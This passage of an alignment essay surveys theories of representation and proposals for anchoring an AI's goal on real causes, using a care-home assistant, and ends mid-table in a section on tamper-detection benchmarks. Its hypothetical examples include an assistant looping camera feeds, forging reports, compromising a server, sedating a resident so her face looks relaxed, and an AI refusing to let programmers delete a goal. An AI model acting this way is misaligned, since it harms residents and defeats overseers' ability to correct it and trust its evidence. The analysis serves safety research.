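The designers could turn Dretske's idea into a rule that attaches the pointer to the common cause of several channels. Suppose the channels are face-reading software, a mattress sensor that registers restlessness, and the nurse's report. On days when Mrs Aldous is unwell, each wrongly indicates that she is well 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. All three are then wrong on 0.05³ of those days, or one in 8,000.

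Suppose all three channels reach the assistant through one office server. On 1 per cent of days someone has compromised the server, and every channel reads "well". The probability that all three are wrong on a bad day rises from 0.000125 to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125, or about 1 per cent, an 81-fold increase. When the three channels agree on a false "well", the compromised server is the cause about 99 times in 100.

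| Channels, each wrong on 5 per cent of bad days | Bad days on which all report "well" |
|---|---|
| Three independent channels | 0.0125% |
| The same three through one server | 1.01% |
| Four channels through the server | 1.00% |
| Three through the server, and a visiting doctor who keeps paper notes | 0.05% |

Adding a fourth channel through the server barely helps, while adding the doctor cuts the error rate by a factor of 20. The designers may also misjudge which channels are separate. If the nurse looks at the mattress reading before she writes her report, the two share a source of error even without the server.

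The server is also a common cause of all three readings, and it is nearer to them than Mrs Aldous is. If the designers tell the assistant to use the nearest common cause, the pointer stops at the server, and if they tell it to use the farthest, the pointer goes past Mrs Aldous to last winter's fall. Adding the doctor helps here too, because the server is then no longer common to every channel.

The 1 per cent figure also depends on the assistant leaving the server alone. If the pointer has stopped at the server, the assistant has reason to compromise it every day, and only the doctor's notes would show that anything was wrong.

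### Errors that depend on correct uses

Jerry Fodor proposed a different answer, *asymmetric dependence*. Crumpled paper that looks a bit like a cat can trigger the thought of a cat, but only because cats trigger it. Cats would still trigger the thought if paper never did. The thought is therefore about cats, and applying it to paper is a mistake.

Fodor's view works well for decoys such as a mannequin under a blanket. It implies that the assistant's count of contented residents is about residents, even though the mannequin also raises it. The mannequin raises the count only because contented residents do, and residents would still raise it if nobody had ever made a mannequin.

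Fodor's account works less well for near causes. On the feed, Mrs Aldous can affect the pain variable only through light, so if patterns of light stopped affecting the variable, she would stop affecting it too. The dependence seems to run in the wrong direction. Fodor replied, much as Dretske did, that no particular pattern is essential, because indefinitely many can serve as evidence of the same thing. That reply fails if every pattern has to pass through one file or server.

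Fodor's theory also concerns an "intact" perceiver and thinker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this seems to rely on an idea of proper functioning, which Fodor wanted to avoid. Biologists can often tell when a frog's brain is damaged. An assistant that has learned to track the camera file may have no visible damage, so the designers would have to know what it was supposed to track before they could call it broken.

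They could still use the asymmetry as a test. They would give the assistant plenty of evidence that relaxed faces no longer indicate comfort in this home, perhaps because a new drug slackens the face. The variable should then stop responding to relaxed faces if it represents comfort, and respond as before if it represents relaxed faces.

### What the state is for

Fodor criticised *teleosemantics*, a family of theories in which what a state represents depends partly on biological function, usually understood as what natural selection favoured it for. Dretske's later work belongs to this family, as do the theories of Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander.

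Millikan looks at the systems that use a representation, which she calls its consumers. The frog's prey-catching system uses activity in the frog's brain to aim the tongue. This helped ancestral frogs survive only when there was food where they snapped, so on her theory the activity represents frog food rather than the retinal image, which does not feed the frog. It is unclear whether this fully solves the distality problem, because frogs normally need light and a retinal image to catch a fly, so both were also present when the activity helped ancestral frogs survive.

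For the assistant, training takes the place of natural selection and ratings take the place of meals. But a convincing loop can earn a five, whereas even a convincing plastic fly gives a frog no nourishment. For training to reinforce its use, the pain variable had to match whatever produced good ratings. On Millikan's theory, the variable therefore seems to represent the manager's verdict, at least where that verdict can differ from Mrs Aldous's condition. The designers could bring the two closer by having a doctor examine residents before each rating.

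A story by Paul Pietroski shows a further difficulty. In it, creatures called kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy this state, so they climb the nearest hill every morning to see the sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads because the climbers escape them. On Millikan's theory, the brain state represents the absence of snorf because that absence made the state useful, and she accepts this consequence. Pietroski thinks it represents red. He points out that the kimu would eagerly join a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag among them.

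Likewise, someone might say that one of the assistant's variables represents well-being because residents were well whenever using the variable helped it succeed. But a sedated woman's relaxed face could still activate the variable, as the red flag sets off the kimu. A designer needs to know this, whoever is right about what the kimu's brain state means.

Causes play a larger role in Neander's theory. She holds that a perceptual state represents what the system has the function of responding to, and that natural selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity the system never had. A frog's eyes do not respond to nutrition, so its perception represents something small, dark and moving. The retinal pattern is also a cause of the frog's perception, but Neander excludes it because the visual system responds to the pattern as a means of responding to the fly, not the other way round.

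In the care home, this means the assistant's perception represents Mrs Aldous's face rather than the pixels, but the designers need it to represent her comfort. On Neander's theory, it cannot do that if the assistant receives the same data whether she is comfortable or heavily sedated. Access to her medication record might help it tell the difference.

### Keeping track through changing appearances

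In *Perceiving the World Outside*, Schulte (2018) argues that even Neander's theory does not solve the distality problem. In one of his cases, as Garson describes it, toads need potassium and catch only the insects that have turned red from eating it. Under the later version of Neander's rule, perception represents the more distal of two candidates when the nearer one carries information about it and not the reverse. The toad's perception would therefore represent potassium, although Neander wanted perception to represent visible properties. The care-home designers would welcome this result, since a grimace indicates pain much as red indicates potassium. But pain also indicates a bad hip, so the rule may select the hip instead of the pain.

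Schulte's own answer relies on *constancy mechanisms*, which keep a perception steady while the sensory input varies. An object one centimetre tall covers 2 degrees of a toad's view at a distance and 32 degrees close up, yet the toad's brain responds in the same way. The object is present every time, although the retinal pattern changes. Schulte adds that a perceptual state represents the most natural of its normal causes, meaning the one least like an arbitrary list. If several causes are equally natural, it represents the most immediate one, so the toad sees a red speck and not potassium.

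If an assistant has only a camera, Schulte's rule probably picks out Mrs Aldous's facial expression. The expression stays the same under different lamps and from different angles, it is a single thing, and it is closer to the camera in the causal chain than the pain is. The rule therefore prevents the pointer from referring to her hip, but the assistant could still satisfy its value by sedating her so that her face relaxes. If the assistant also has a microphone and written reports, her expression no longer causes all the evidence, and the pain becomes a better candidate. But Schulte offers his theory only for perception, and Garson notes that the standard constancy mechanisms each work within one sense.

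Garson prefers Dretske's more general account and thinks that Schulte's preference for natural causes is an ad hoc way to exclude lists. *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* (Schulte 2022) defends the proposal against these criticisms. The preference may well be ad hoc as an explanation of what toads see. But designers are choosing what the assistant's goal should be about, so they may exclude lists simply because lists are no use to them.

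Balthazar raises a more practical objection in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*. He imagines animals that have a constancy mechanism but whose ancestors lived in such uniform conditions that an object always produced the same pattern of light. The mechanism was never used, so the pattern, like the object, was present on every occasion that mattered to natural selection. Balthazar calls this a minor complaint that Schulte could probably answer, but it is a serious one for an assistant trained in a single bedroom with one camera and one lamp. The designers should vary the cameras, lighting and nurses during training so that no near cause is always present.

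Balthazar's main argument, from the science of colour, is that even varied conditions leave some proximal stimulation present throughout. He also describes the difficulty that constancy mechanisms have to overcome, which is that the light reaching the eye depends on both the surface and the lighting. A white object in dim light can send the eye as much light as a grey one in bright light. Judging people's pain from what they show poses the same problem. If Mrs Aldous's pain is eight out of ten and she shows half of it, she may look like a neighbour whose pain is four and who shows all of it. An assistant can tell them apart only if it knows something else about them, such as which of them tends to understate things.

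### When the human's concept has no counterpart

All these answers help to choose between variables the assistant already has. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) starts instead with the world model of the person the AI is supposed to help. People value latent variables in their own models, and an AI has to find out which variables in its model, if any, correspond to these. Wentworth considers this matching the main conceptual obstacle to alignment, and thinks the difficulty lies in the pointers rather than in the values. The 2026 theorems about honest answers assume that the matching is already done.

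Some concepts, such as "tree", should be easy to match. Trees occur in many places, and examining one probably reveals something about the others, so even an alien with a very different world model could notice the pattern. In later work on "natural latents", Wentworth tries to specify when such a match is guaranteed. However, the concept of a perpetual motion machine probably corresponds to nothing.

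The mismatch makes it hard for an AI to be helpful. Suppose a medieval monk runs an infirmary and wants his patients' humours in balance. An AI that adopts his model of the body will make bad predictions and bleed patients. If it uses modern medicine, it will predict much better, but it will find no humours to balance.

Asking people to rank the AI's proposed actions does not avoid this, because some actions may not fit their models. Wentworth's example is genetic engineering, which a premodern thinker might have had no way to represent. Observing what people do does not avoid it either, because someone may care about strangers whom none of their choices affect. The care-home manager, for example, may care a great deal about residents of other homes without this ever showing in her ratings.

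Abram Demski, who described the labelling goal, later tried to separate several problems that readers had treated as one. One is that people cannot evaluate whole worlds, another is that the data on their behaviour fit many possible values, and a third is that an AI may manipulate them. He thinks Wentworth's main subject is a further problem, that an AI may not divide up the world as people do.

Demski's example is depression. People talk about it as one hidden condition that causes symptoms such as low mood and poor sleep, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. Suppose people could understand only the first model, and an AI used only the second. The AI might know far more about treating these problems and still have no variable for the thing people want to be rid of. It should not try to convince them that their depression is cured. It also should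 not switch to their cruder model, because its treatment would then be less effective.

Wentworth proposes translating between the two models. Demski thinks this is nearly right, but that there may be no good translation, in which case the AI should fail gracefully instead of using the least bad one. He suggests starting from what people can reasonably believe about the AI. You might trust a brilliant psychiatrist to judge how depressed you are better than you can, even if her theory of depression is new to you. Similarly, people might come to believe that an AI's estimates track what they care about better than their own estimates do.

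The estimates have to track the truth, as people understand it, and not people's opinions, because an AI could deceive people into opinions that match its estimates. The suggestion is weak because an AI can also win trust by deception. Demski mentions that people can examine the AI's design to judge whether it is trying to fool them, but this helps only as far as they understand the design.

He also reworked Wentworth's example of valuing the happiness of ghosts, which seems to pose no problem if there are no ghosts to help. In his version, someone tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors, justifies honesty, hard work and not murdering relatives as ways of pleasing them, and then learns that there are no ghosts. An AI might be able to predict how this person's values would change and serve the new ones. But the person may not trust that change, because they know they would eventually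 find something to believe and doubt that it would be good. An AI that simply adopted their first reaction would ignore this doubt. Demski thinks such a person needs philosophical help working out how to respond.

One reader was less worried, because most of a person's values, such as protecting their family, would probably remain without the ghosts. Another pointed out that someone who burns incense for ghosts may also do it to fit in, or because they like incense. Without the ghosts, an AI has to decide which of these other motives should count.

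### "Being well" and "person" in the care home

"Being well" is probably a concept like depression. The assistant may have good variables for Mrs Aldous's pain, sleep, appetite, strength and loneliness, and none for how well she is overall. This hardly matters while all of these improve together. A stronger painkiller, though, might leave her comfortable but too drowsy to enjoy her daughter's visit. The manager may never have settled what "well" means in such a case, so the assistant may have no existing answer to find.

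By Demski's standard, the manager could accept the assistant's finer account of well-being as she might accept a good geriatrician's. She could build trust by checking its forecasts, such as that Mrs Aldous will walk to the dining room by Friday. Successful forecasts would show that the assistant understands Mrs Aldous's strength, but not how much weight it gives to a walk compared with a visit. The manager should ask Mrs Aldous about that.

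"Person" looks easier, because each resident is a living body with a name and a history, and any competent world model of the home will represent each of them.

The concept is less secure when people disagree about what remains of someone. Suppose another resident, Mr Lindqvist, has severe dementia. His daughter visits every Sunday because she believes he still knows her. The assistant's model may contain his pulse, his restlessness and the calming effect of her voice, but nothing that corresponds to his knowing her. The model might be wrong about that. If it is right, the daughter is in a similar position to the person who learns that there are no ghosts, and she too may not trust her first reaction. The assistant could avoid the difficulty by replacing "he knows her" with "he is calmer when he hears her voice", but then a recording of her voice would do just as well as her visits.

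## Methods for anchoring a goal on the causes of observations

Once the designers have decided that the assistant's goal should be about how Mrs Aldous is, they need an *anchor*, a rule or training method that fixes the value pointer on that cause of the data. The anchor has to hold even when the assistant later finds easier ways to make the evidence look good. Some proposals require little more than an account of how people's words depend on the facts, while others assume a complete model of the physical world, which no care home has.

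### Treating people's statements as evidence

An AI that treats its goals as correct by definition has a reason to resist correction. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) gives the example of an AI with three goals whose programmers want to delete the third. If the AI lets them, its future self will pursue only two of its three current goals, so it refuses.

His remedy, *external reference semantics*, is to make the AI's description of its goal a hypothesis about something outside the AI. What the programmers type is then evidence about that thing. Suppose the assistant is 90 per cent sure that letting Mrs Aldous sleep through breakfast is good for her. With Yudkowsky's figures moved to the care home, the manager's reaction has these effects:

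| What the manager does | Chance of this if the lie-in is good for her | Chance of this if it is bad for her | Assistant's confidence afterwards that it is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that it is good | 80% | 1% | 99.86% |
| Says that it is bad | 0.01% | 90% | 0.10% |
| Says nothing | 19.99% | 9% | 95.24% |

Silence counts slightly in favour of the lie-in, because people are more likely to remark on something bad.

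If the assistant typed the manager's approval into its own log, its confidence would stay at 90 per cent, because those words would give it no more evidence than a five that it had arranged itself. The same is true of a loop that would make the manager approve of anything, provided the assistant's world model includes the loop's effect on her.

The uncertainty also gives the assistant a reason to ask. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI has a 90 per cent chance of choosing correctly if it asks and a 50 per cent chance if it guesses. Asking is better whichever answer is right, so the AI can see that it should ask without knowing the answer. For the same reason, it should avoid actions that would cut it off from further evidence.

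Yudkowsky wants an AI to pursue the thing outside itself that its goal concept approximately describes. If the AI instead pursued whatever the concept contained at the time, it could succeed by replacing the contents with something easy. If it pursued the concept's present contents, it would resist improvements to them. Yudkowsky warns that attaching probabilities to goals does not tie them to the external thing, because if a typed "good" simply raises a goal's probability, the goal has become a proxy for the typing.

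The designers have to supply the link between the words and the facts. In Yudkowsky's diagrams, the programmers know what is good and their knowledge causes what they type, but the AI believes this largely because the programmers typed it in. He acknowledges the circularity and does not think it fatal. A more serious difficulty arises in the care home, where the manager's words are better evidence of her opinion than of Mrs Aldous's condition. An assistant that drew its own diagram might well put the manager's opinion in the place the designers intended for Mrs Aldous.

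Yudkowsky illustrates something similar in a series of short dialogues. A programmer tells an AI to love its mother and father, and it proposes to turn the universe into copies of him. After one fix, the AI decides that its real goal is his satisfaction and offers to rewire his brain. After a second, it gladly accepts his correction, but it has already transformed the Midwest. It thinks to ask him first only in the last dialogue, after further additions to the design, which was never built.

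### The apricot problem in full

Arbital turns the apricot on the plate into a problem that someone could program. It has these variables at each time *t*:

| Variable | Role | Care-home counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| E₁ to Eₙ | Hidden facts about the environment | Everything about the home that matters to the assistant's work |
| E₁ | The intended goal, an apricot on the plate | Mrs Aldous is well |
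| S | What the agent perceives, a complicated function of the hidden facts | The camera files and reports |
| A | The agent's action | The assistant's commands |
| R | A simple reward signal that depends on the facts and the action | The manager's evening rating |

The facts at the next moment depend on the present facts and the agent's action.

In the first phase of training, the programmers restrict the range of actions. If an action is a list of numbers, for instance, they might clip each number to between 0 and 0.5. Only the first *m* facts vary during this phase, and Eₘ₊₁ to Eₙ stay at zero. While those facts stay at zero, the reward matches the goal, so the agent gets the reward exactly when the apricot is on the plate. In the care home, the facts that stay at zero might include whether the feed is a loop and whether someone has altered the rating software. The assistant would start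 without access to the feed or the software.

Then the programmers widen the range. Some non-zero values of the remaining facts now produce reward without an apricot, and more easily than apricots do. An agent trained by ordinary methods would probably learn to supply apricots in the first phase and switch to the easier sources afterwards. An agent that solves the problem must keep acting as though it wanted E₁ and use its new actions to get E₁ more effectively. An agent that stopped learning would fail the second requirement.

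The goal must not be permanently tied to any part of the agent's perception. If one camera channel always showed the truth about the apricot, an agent that had only learned to maximise that channel would appear to have solved the problem. So at some point the agent must become able to corrupt its own perceptions, as an advanced AI could by putting a television screen in front of any camera.

Yudkowsky also gave a shorter version in 2016. The algorithm must have a causal model of its environment, be able to form concepts at any level of that model, including raw sense data, and be able to learn and pursue a goal concept. It must also be able to spoof its senses or make fakes. It passes if it still pursues only the causal version of the goal. The ability to cheat matters because an agent without it would pass whatever its goal was.

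The rewards in the first phase are as ambiguous as the care home's ratings, so a solution needs another source of information. According to Arbital's entry, nobody had tested the problem when the entry was written.

### Finding the cause or learning not to tamper

The first of the entry's two approaches is *causal identification*, in which the agent learns a causal model and the designers point it at one latent cause of its data. Statisticians already have methods for latent causes in Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables joined by arrows and probabilities. The entry suggests assuming that the environment has this form, which would make the approach less general. The designers then need a way to single out E₁ while the agent is passive and not interfering with their signals. They also need a training method that keeps the agent working on E₁ once it can take more actions. These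 are requirements for a solution, and an algorithm that meets them still has to be found. The common-cause rule for Mrs Aldous's pain would be one candidate for singling out E₁, but it would bring the same problems with servers and hips.

The second approach trains the agent not to tamper. The designers add a signal, Q, which means "that was a fake way of getting the reward". They widen the agent's range of action step by step, and each step offers a new and easier way to cheat. Q flags the cheating during the early steps. The designers then change the algorithm, switch Q off and keep widening the range. They hope the agent will generalize from the early steps and avoid the new ways to cheat, while still getting better at producing apricots.

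In the care home, the assistant might first get access to the video system, with a technician flagging any looped footage, and then to the report database, with the technician flagging forgeries. When it later got access to the medication records, nobody would flag anything. The assistant would also eventually have to be able to tamper with the technician's messages, because a signal it could never corrupt would assume away the problem the exercise is meant to study.

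Yudkowsky thought the second approach was worth trying and closer to what people could attempt with the software of the time. He still preferred the first, because an agent trained not to tamper may learn only to avoid interference that it causes itself. He had more hope that an agent with a goal about apricots would keep producing them when somebody else interfered with the reward button.

Suppose the night porter loops Mrs Aldous's feed to hide that he skipped his rounds. An assistant that has learned only not to tamper has broken no rule, and its feed shows that she is comfortable. If its goal depended on her actual condition instead, it would have a reason to send a nurse. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the two approaches might converge in the best case, because an agent might learn to identify causes in order to avoid tampering.

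### Variables that two models must share

Designers who use causal identification need some reason to expect that the assistant's world model contains the variable they have in mind. Wentworth and David Lorell have tried to provide such a reason with *natural latents*.

A latent variable is natural with respect to two observations if it meets two conditions. The first, *mediation*, is that once you know the latent variable, you can learn nothing more about either observation from the other. The second, *redundancy*, is that you can work out the latent variable from either observation alone. For example, the bias of a bent coin approximately meets both conditions for two batches of a thousand tosses. You can estimate the bias from either batch to within a couple of percentage points, and if you already know it, you learn nothing about the second batch by looking at the first.

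In the care home example, suppose the two observations are a camera file and a nurse's report, and for simplicity that either is enough to work out Mrs Aldous's pain. The assistant's world model may be very strange, but suppose it makes the same predictions about files and reports as the designers' model, and one of its variables accounts for all the agreement between the file and the report. Once that variable's value is fixed, the file and the report are independent. Her pain can still be worked out from either one, and the two answers must match. Two independent quantities that always match cannot vary, so fixing the variable also fixes her pain. A translation from the variable to the designers' concept of her pain therefore exists.

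Real reports are fallible, so the exact argument would be of little use alone. In 2025, Wentworth and Lorell proved a version that tolerates small errors in both conditions. They also showed that, without further assumptions, no broader conditions guarantee such a translation. Their work is the best mathematical support so far for the hope that an AI's model will contain recognisable versions of ordinary human concepts.

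The theorem does much less to attach a goal to the right cause. Suppose the office keeps two copies of each camera file on separate disks, and the two observations are those copies. The file's content meets both conditions exactly, because either copy reveals it and, once it is known, neither copy adds information about the other. By this standard, the camera file is more natural than the pain, which a nurse can misjudge. The designers have to choose observations for which the pain is the natural latent, which requires much of the knowledge about near and far causes that they hoped the theorem would make unnecessary. The theorem also guarantees that a translation exists but gives no way to find it inside a trained network.

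### Searching for the model with the most familiar objects

*Half-baked idea*, an informal proposal posted to the forum LessWrong in 2025, would select the cause of an observation by how it behaves. If a camera films a room full of animals, the shapes on the screen have certain sizes and move continuously at certain relative speeds. The designers would give the AI a list of such properties and have it search for the world model that contains the most things that have these properties. A model of the screen alone contains only the animals in view, while a model of the world also contains many that never appear on camera, so the search should select the model of the world.

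The list comes from ordinary human activities, such as walking, moving things about and staying in one place. The proposal's argument is that people mostly care about things they can affect this way. Its example is a video game in which everything consists of coloured balls the size of tennis balls. As the player moves, a random-number generator makes individual balls swap places. The player wants to push boxes to a certain spot. Boxes are much easier to control by walking and pushing than single balls or particles of light, so the AI should be able to work out that its goal concerns boxes.

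The proposal needs a limit on the complexity of the models, because otherwise the AI could invent any number of suitable objects. The post leaves the choice of limit open. One reader thought that the AI might assign the properties to atoms, quantum fields or the cells of a person's body, and that getting the assignment right would probably require communication with people. The reader also complained that the method leaves too much of the work of defining what is good to the people who write the list. Demonstrations in simple grid worlds would not be convincing, because they often let researchers cheat on these points.

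The post's author replied that the method was never meant to teach morals, and that the resulting model would be so easy to interpret that people could tell a real strawberry from a picture of one and choose the real one. Even if that is true, the method was supposed to make that choice unnecessary. The method cannot make the choice by counting objects, because the author accepts that sense data are part of the world, so a model with the most familiar objects may also include the pictures.

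In the care home, Mrs Aldous hardly moves when she dozes, while the robot vacuum cleaner covers the whole day room, so the search might pick out the vacuum cleaner instead of her. Even if it found her, the designers would still need a way to identify her pain, which has no size or speed.

### Reading a person's values from a brain

June Ku starts from human thought. People already want things in the world, as Mrs Aldous does when she wants her hip mended, so an AI could work out what her thoughts refer to and aim at the same things. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (Ku, 2019) assumes unlimited computing power and a finely detailed causal model of the whole world, including every adult's brain.

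The procedure first searches for a decision algorithm, with components such as beliefs and preferences, that matches the causal processes in a brain. It favours the candidate that best compresses the brain's behaviour while interpreting the person charitably. It then assigns meanings to the algorithm's parts. The simplest parts are sense data, which refer only to their own occurrence. More complex thoughts combine these using logic and causation, so a thought can mean "the cause of this ache and that stiffness".

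On Ku's account, a brain's desires count as being about the causes of its observations, rather than the observations themselves, when that interpretation better explains its reasoning and behaviour. Suppose Mrs Aldous has an ache and asks for an X-ray, which is uncomfortable and won't relieve it. A desire about the cause of the ache explains her request much better than a desire about the ache itself.

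One critic compared the brain to a thermostat, in which a bending metal strip opens a switch. The thermostat aims at a warmer room if the switch controls a heater and a cooler room if it controls an air conditioner, but nobody can tell which by examining the strip. Ku answered that the meaning of a thought can be a rule in the brain that picks out a referent in each possible world, so the referent depends on the world.

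The critic agreed with much of this but asked who the better explanation is supposed to be better for. A being with perfect knowledge of physics could predict, atom by atom, that Mrs Aldous would request an X-ray, without mentioning a desire. The critic would want such a being to interpret people by those people's own standards. Ku's formula favors simple and charitable interpretations, so the question becomes whether that standard is close enough to ours.

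After finding a brain's values, the procedure works out what they would become if the person better followed their own standards for deciding what to value. It simulates many continuations of the brain and gives less weight to those in which unrelated influences, such as noise or bias, changed the person's values. It then translates the results into events in the world so that it can compare and combine different people's values.

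Ku wrote all of this as a program in the language setlX. At one point, about 42 per cent of its procedures had automated tests, mostly the easier ones, since present machines can't run code meant for an infinitely powerful computer. A reader doubted that anyone knew how to carry out the step that maps each brain to its rational self's values. Ku replied that the program's only strictly uncomputable quantity is a measure of complexity, which has finite approximations, and that the rest is computable but would take an unimaginable amount of computation.

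Ku's initial assumptions settle most of the problem in the care home case. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* confirms that the first version takes the world's basic categories as given, perhaps from an oracle. A complete causal model already distinguishes Mrs Aldous from her footage, and it contains no brain inside the mannequin. The real assistant has to use camera files and reports to infer where the people are, and Ku's procedure begins after that inference has succeeded.

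### Finding the user by what she could have prevented

Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, short for "precursor detection, classification and assistance", tries to identify the person by a certain causal relation they have to the AI. It then uses their past behavior to infer what they want.

One method relies on a theory that Kosoy and Appel developed in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* for agents reasoning about a universe that includes them. Each of an agent's hypotheses covers both the physical world and the results of computations. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines which computations the physical world is running. Roughly, if a robot would turn left when a program's output is 0 and right when it is 1, the program is running somewhere in that world. Since the theory can represent a mind as a program, the AI can use it to look for minds.

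A *precursor* is an agent that could have stopped the AI from existing by acting differently. The person who pressed the start button is a precursor. A cat that could have gnawed through the power cable may be one too, and so are distant aliens who could have invaded before the AI was built. The AI has to sort precursors into humans, irrelevant agents and possible enemies, probably using a rough scientific model of what a human is. To find the user, it looks for the precursor with the quickest two-way influence on it, meaning someone who soon sees what it does and whose actions soon reach its sensors.

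The AI then infers the user's goal from behaviour, penalising complicated goals. If Alice takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a basket of fruit and vegetables, "pick red things" is a simpler explanation than a list of the four. The AI uses only behaviour from before it existed, so it gains nothing by changing what the user wants. It also has no reward button or approval channel to corrupt. An agent that the AI builds later cannot become the user, because that agent could not have prevented the AI from existing.

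In the care home, the rule might choose the wrong person. The manager bought the assistant, but the duty nurse sits in front of its screen all day and could have unplugged it on the first morning. Mrs Aldous sees almost nothing of what the assistant does. Her welfare would then matter only as far as the nurse had shown that she cared about it. If the nurse had always responded to alarms but never checked for problems without one, a penalty on complicated goals might favour "keep the alarms quiet" over "keep the residents well".

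PreDCA has a decoy problem of its own. An AI that prefers simple hypotheses might suspect that it is in a simulation, and whoever runs that simulation would then also be a precursor. Kosoy first proposed discarding any hypothesis with a hostile precursor. A later proposal relies on how quickly the user and the AI respond to each other. A simulation that matches everything the AI sees must also compute the user's responses, so its operators cannot get closer to the AI than the user is. A critic still doubted that any training procedure could guarantee protection against every such hypothesis.

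Kosoy's list of PreDCA's weaknesses includes possible holes in the definition of a precursor and the lack of a concrete plan for the classifier. The definition depends on what would have happened if a person had not created the AI. If a hypothesis already implies that she did create it, the theory's usual method yields a contradiction. Kosoy has suggested repairs that consider less specific hypotheses. Another weakness is that once the AI is confident that it has identified its users correctly, it will defer to them only as far as their inferred goals require. If it has concluded that the duty nurse is its user, the manager may find it hard to change that conclusion. PreDCA is still a mathematical programme, and Kosoy has said that reaching real-world demonstrations would take many people many years.

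### Starting from a saved file

Tamsin Leake's QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval", anchors the goal on a piece of data, which is much easier to describe exactly than a person is. Suppose the manager saves a question in a file on her computer at nine in the morning and an answer at five in the afternoon. The AI's goal depends on what answer would have been there at five if the file at nine had contained a different question, such as a request for a good way to score the AI's possible actions. The AI estimates what that scoring would be and takes the action it expects to score best.

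Leake and Persson's *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* describes how to find the question and the answer. The formula ranges over every possible computational universe and, within each one, over pairs of programs. The first program splits a state of the world into the file and everything else, and the second puts the world back together with another file of the same length. The formula gives more weight to simple and fast programs, and to replacements that leave the world's past largely unchanged.

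To narrow the search, the designers also provide two very large collections of data, one from before the question and one that must come after it. These might contain the AI's own code and a copy of Wikipedia.

Someone could try to capture the goal by planting a copy of the file elsewhere. The formula therefore prioritises the states closest in time where the programs work. It also requires each answer to carry a signature produced by a function that must require too much computation for the AI, even with superintelligent tricks. The formalisation assumes that a suitable function exists but does not supply one.

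The search might still find the wrong thing. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* predicts that the extraction programs will return garbage in the vast majority of other worlds, and expresses hope that the correct cases will outweigh the noise. *QACI*, a note on the location problem, suggests rejecting or discounting pairs of locations whose causal order is wrong. This would rule out an "answer" that existed before the question, but not every unrelated file that came later.

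QACI never defines a person, so whatever turns the new question into the new answer between nine and five fills that role. The manager's judgement shapes the goal if she spends the day thinking about her residents, but a colleague's does if the colleague is at her desk that day. The answer can also bring back the original problem. If the manager writes that the best actions are those after which the feed shows comfortable residents, she has given the assistant the camera goal, even if QACI has reliably located her file.

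Nobody can run QACI as it stands. Leake and Persson believe they have filled in most of the critical details, but they posit several components. Their organisation, Orthogonal, treats designing an AI that could pursue such a formal goal as a further task.

### The proposals against a loop, a false report and a mannequin

The entries below assume that each proposal works as its author intends. For Ku's procedure, PreDCA and QACI, that includes an accurate model of the world.

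| Proposal | Looped footage | False report | Mannequin | State of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External reference semantics | Discounts approval won with a loop that its model includes | Discounts a known forgery, but an honest mistake can mislead it | Depends on what people have said about mannequins | Design on paper |
| Causal identification | No gain if the goal is on her condition | No gain if the goal is on her condition | Depends on whether the designers singled out a resident or a humanlike figure | Requirements without an algorithm |
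| Learning not to tamper | Does not loop the feed, but may accept the porter's loop | Does not forge a report, but may accept a nurse's | No protection unless the extra signal covered decoys | Untested when Arbital described it |
| Natural latents | The camera file can qualify as well as her pain does | A report kept in two copies can qualify too | "Humanlike figure" may qualify as well as "resident" | Theorems, with no method for finding the variable in a network |
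| *Half-baked idea* | People must still choose her over her image | Not addressed | Excluded if it never moves, but so might a sleeping resident be | Informal sketch |
| Ku's procedure | Does not change what her values refer to | Does not change what her values refer to | Has no brain, so it has no values to serve | Code for an unlimited computer, partly tested |
| PreDCA | Does not change who the user is | Matters if the user's past behaviour suggests that she wanted good reports | Cannot be the user | Mathematical programme, not built |
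| QACI | Pays if the answer scores the feed | Pays if the answer scores reports | Cannot write the answer, but the answer may fail to exclude it | Partial formalisation that nobody can run |

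## Checking for tampered sensors and reports

No care home can yet install one of these anchors, and a home that had one would still need to check whether it worked. Most of the evidence the designers see will be reassuring. For example, the camera shows Mrs Aldous resting, the mattress sensor registers a quiet night, and the nurse's report contains no complaints. The designers have to find out whether she is well or the evidence has been tampered with.

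### Giving the camera a random test

The designers can easily test for a recording, because it cannot respond to anything that happens after it was made. Arms inspectors have a similar problem, because a country might alter a radiation detector to hide the diversion of nuclear material. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) proposes changing a detector's settings at random and recording how its output changes. The responses form a signature, and if the detector later responds differently, someone may have altered it. The method caught representative tampering attempts. *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (2026) uses the signature of one detector to check another of the same type. This is harder, because manufacturing differences and wear also change the output.

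In the care home, a technician could change the brightness or zoom of Mrs Aldous's camera at random moments. A live feed would change at once, unlike a replay of last Tuesday's footage. But an assistant that could read the technician's commands might apply the same changes to the old footage. The test also could not detect that Mrs Aldous had been sedated, because the footage of her would be genuine.

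### Several measurements and some trusted days

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) provides datasets that researchers can use to practise detecting tampering. Each example has a text, several yes-or-no measurements, and a true answer that the developers of a detector do not see. In the *trusted set*, people understand what happened well enough to rule out tampering, so every measurement matches the truth. The *untrusted set* covers a wider range of examples, including harder ones, and its measurements are sometimes wrong.

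When every measurement of an untrusted example looks good, the example is a *real positive* if the outcome is good and a *fake positive* if the outcome is bad. The detector has to tell these apart without training on any labelled fakes. In the care home, a trusted day might be one that a doctor spent with Mrs Aldous before the assistant had any control over the feed. Every day after it gained control would be untrusted.

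The researchers evaluate a detector by its *AUROC*, which here is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen real positive higher than a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Dataset | Intended outcome | Measurements | Example of a fake positive | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A list in a short program still contains a diamond | The contents' greatest shine, greatest hardness and printed description | A thief takes the diamond, while other code leaves a hard rock and rewrites the functions that report shine and contents | 25,000 in each of eight versions |
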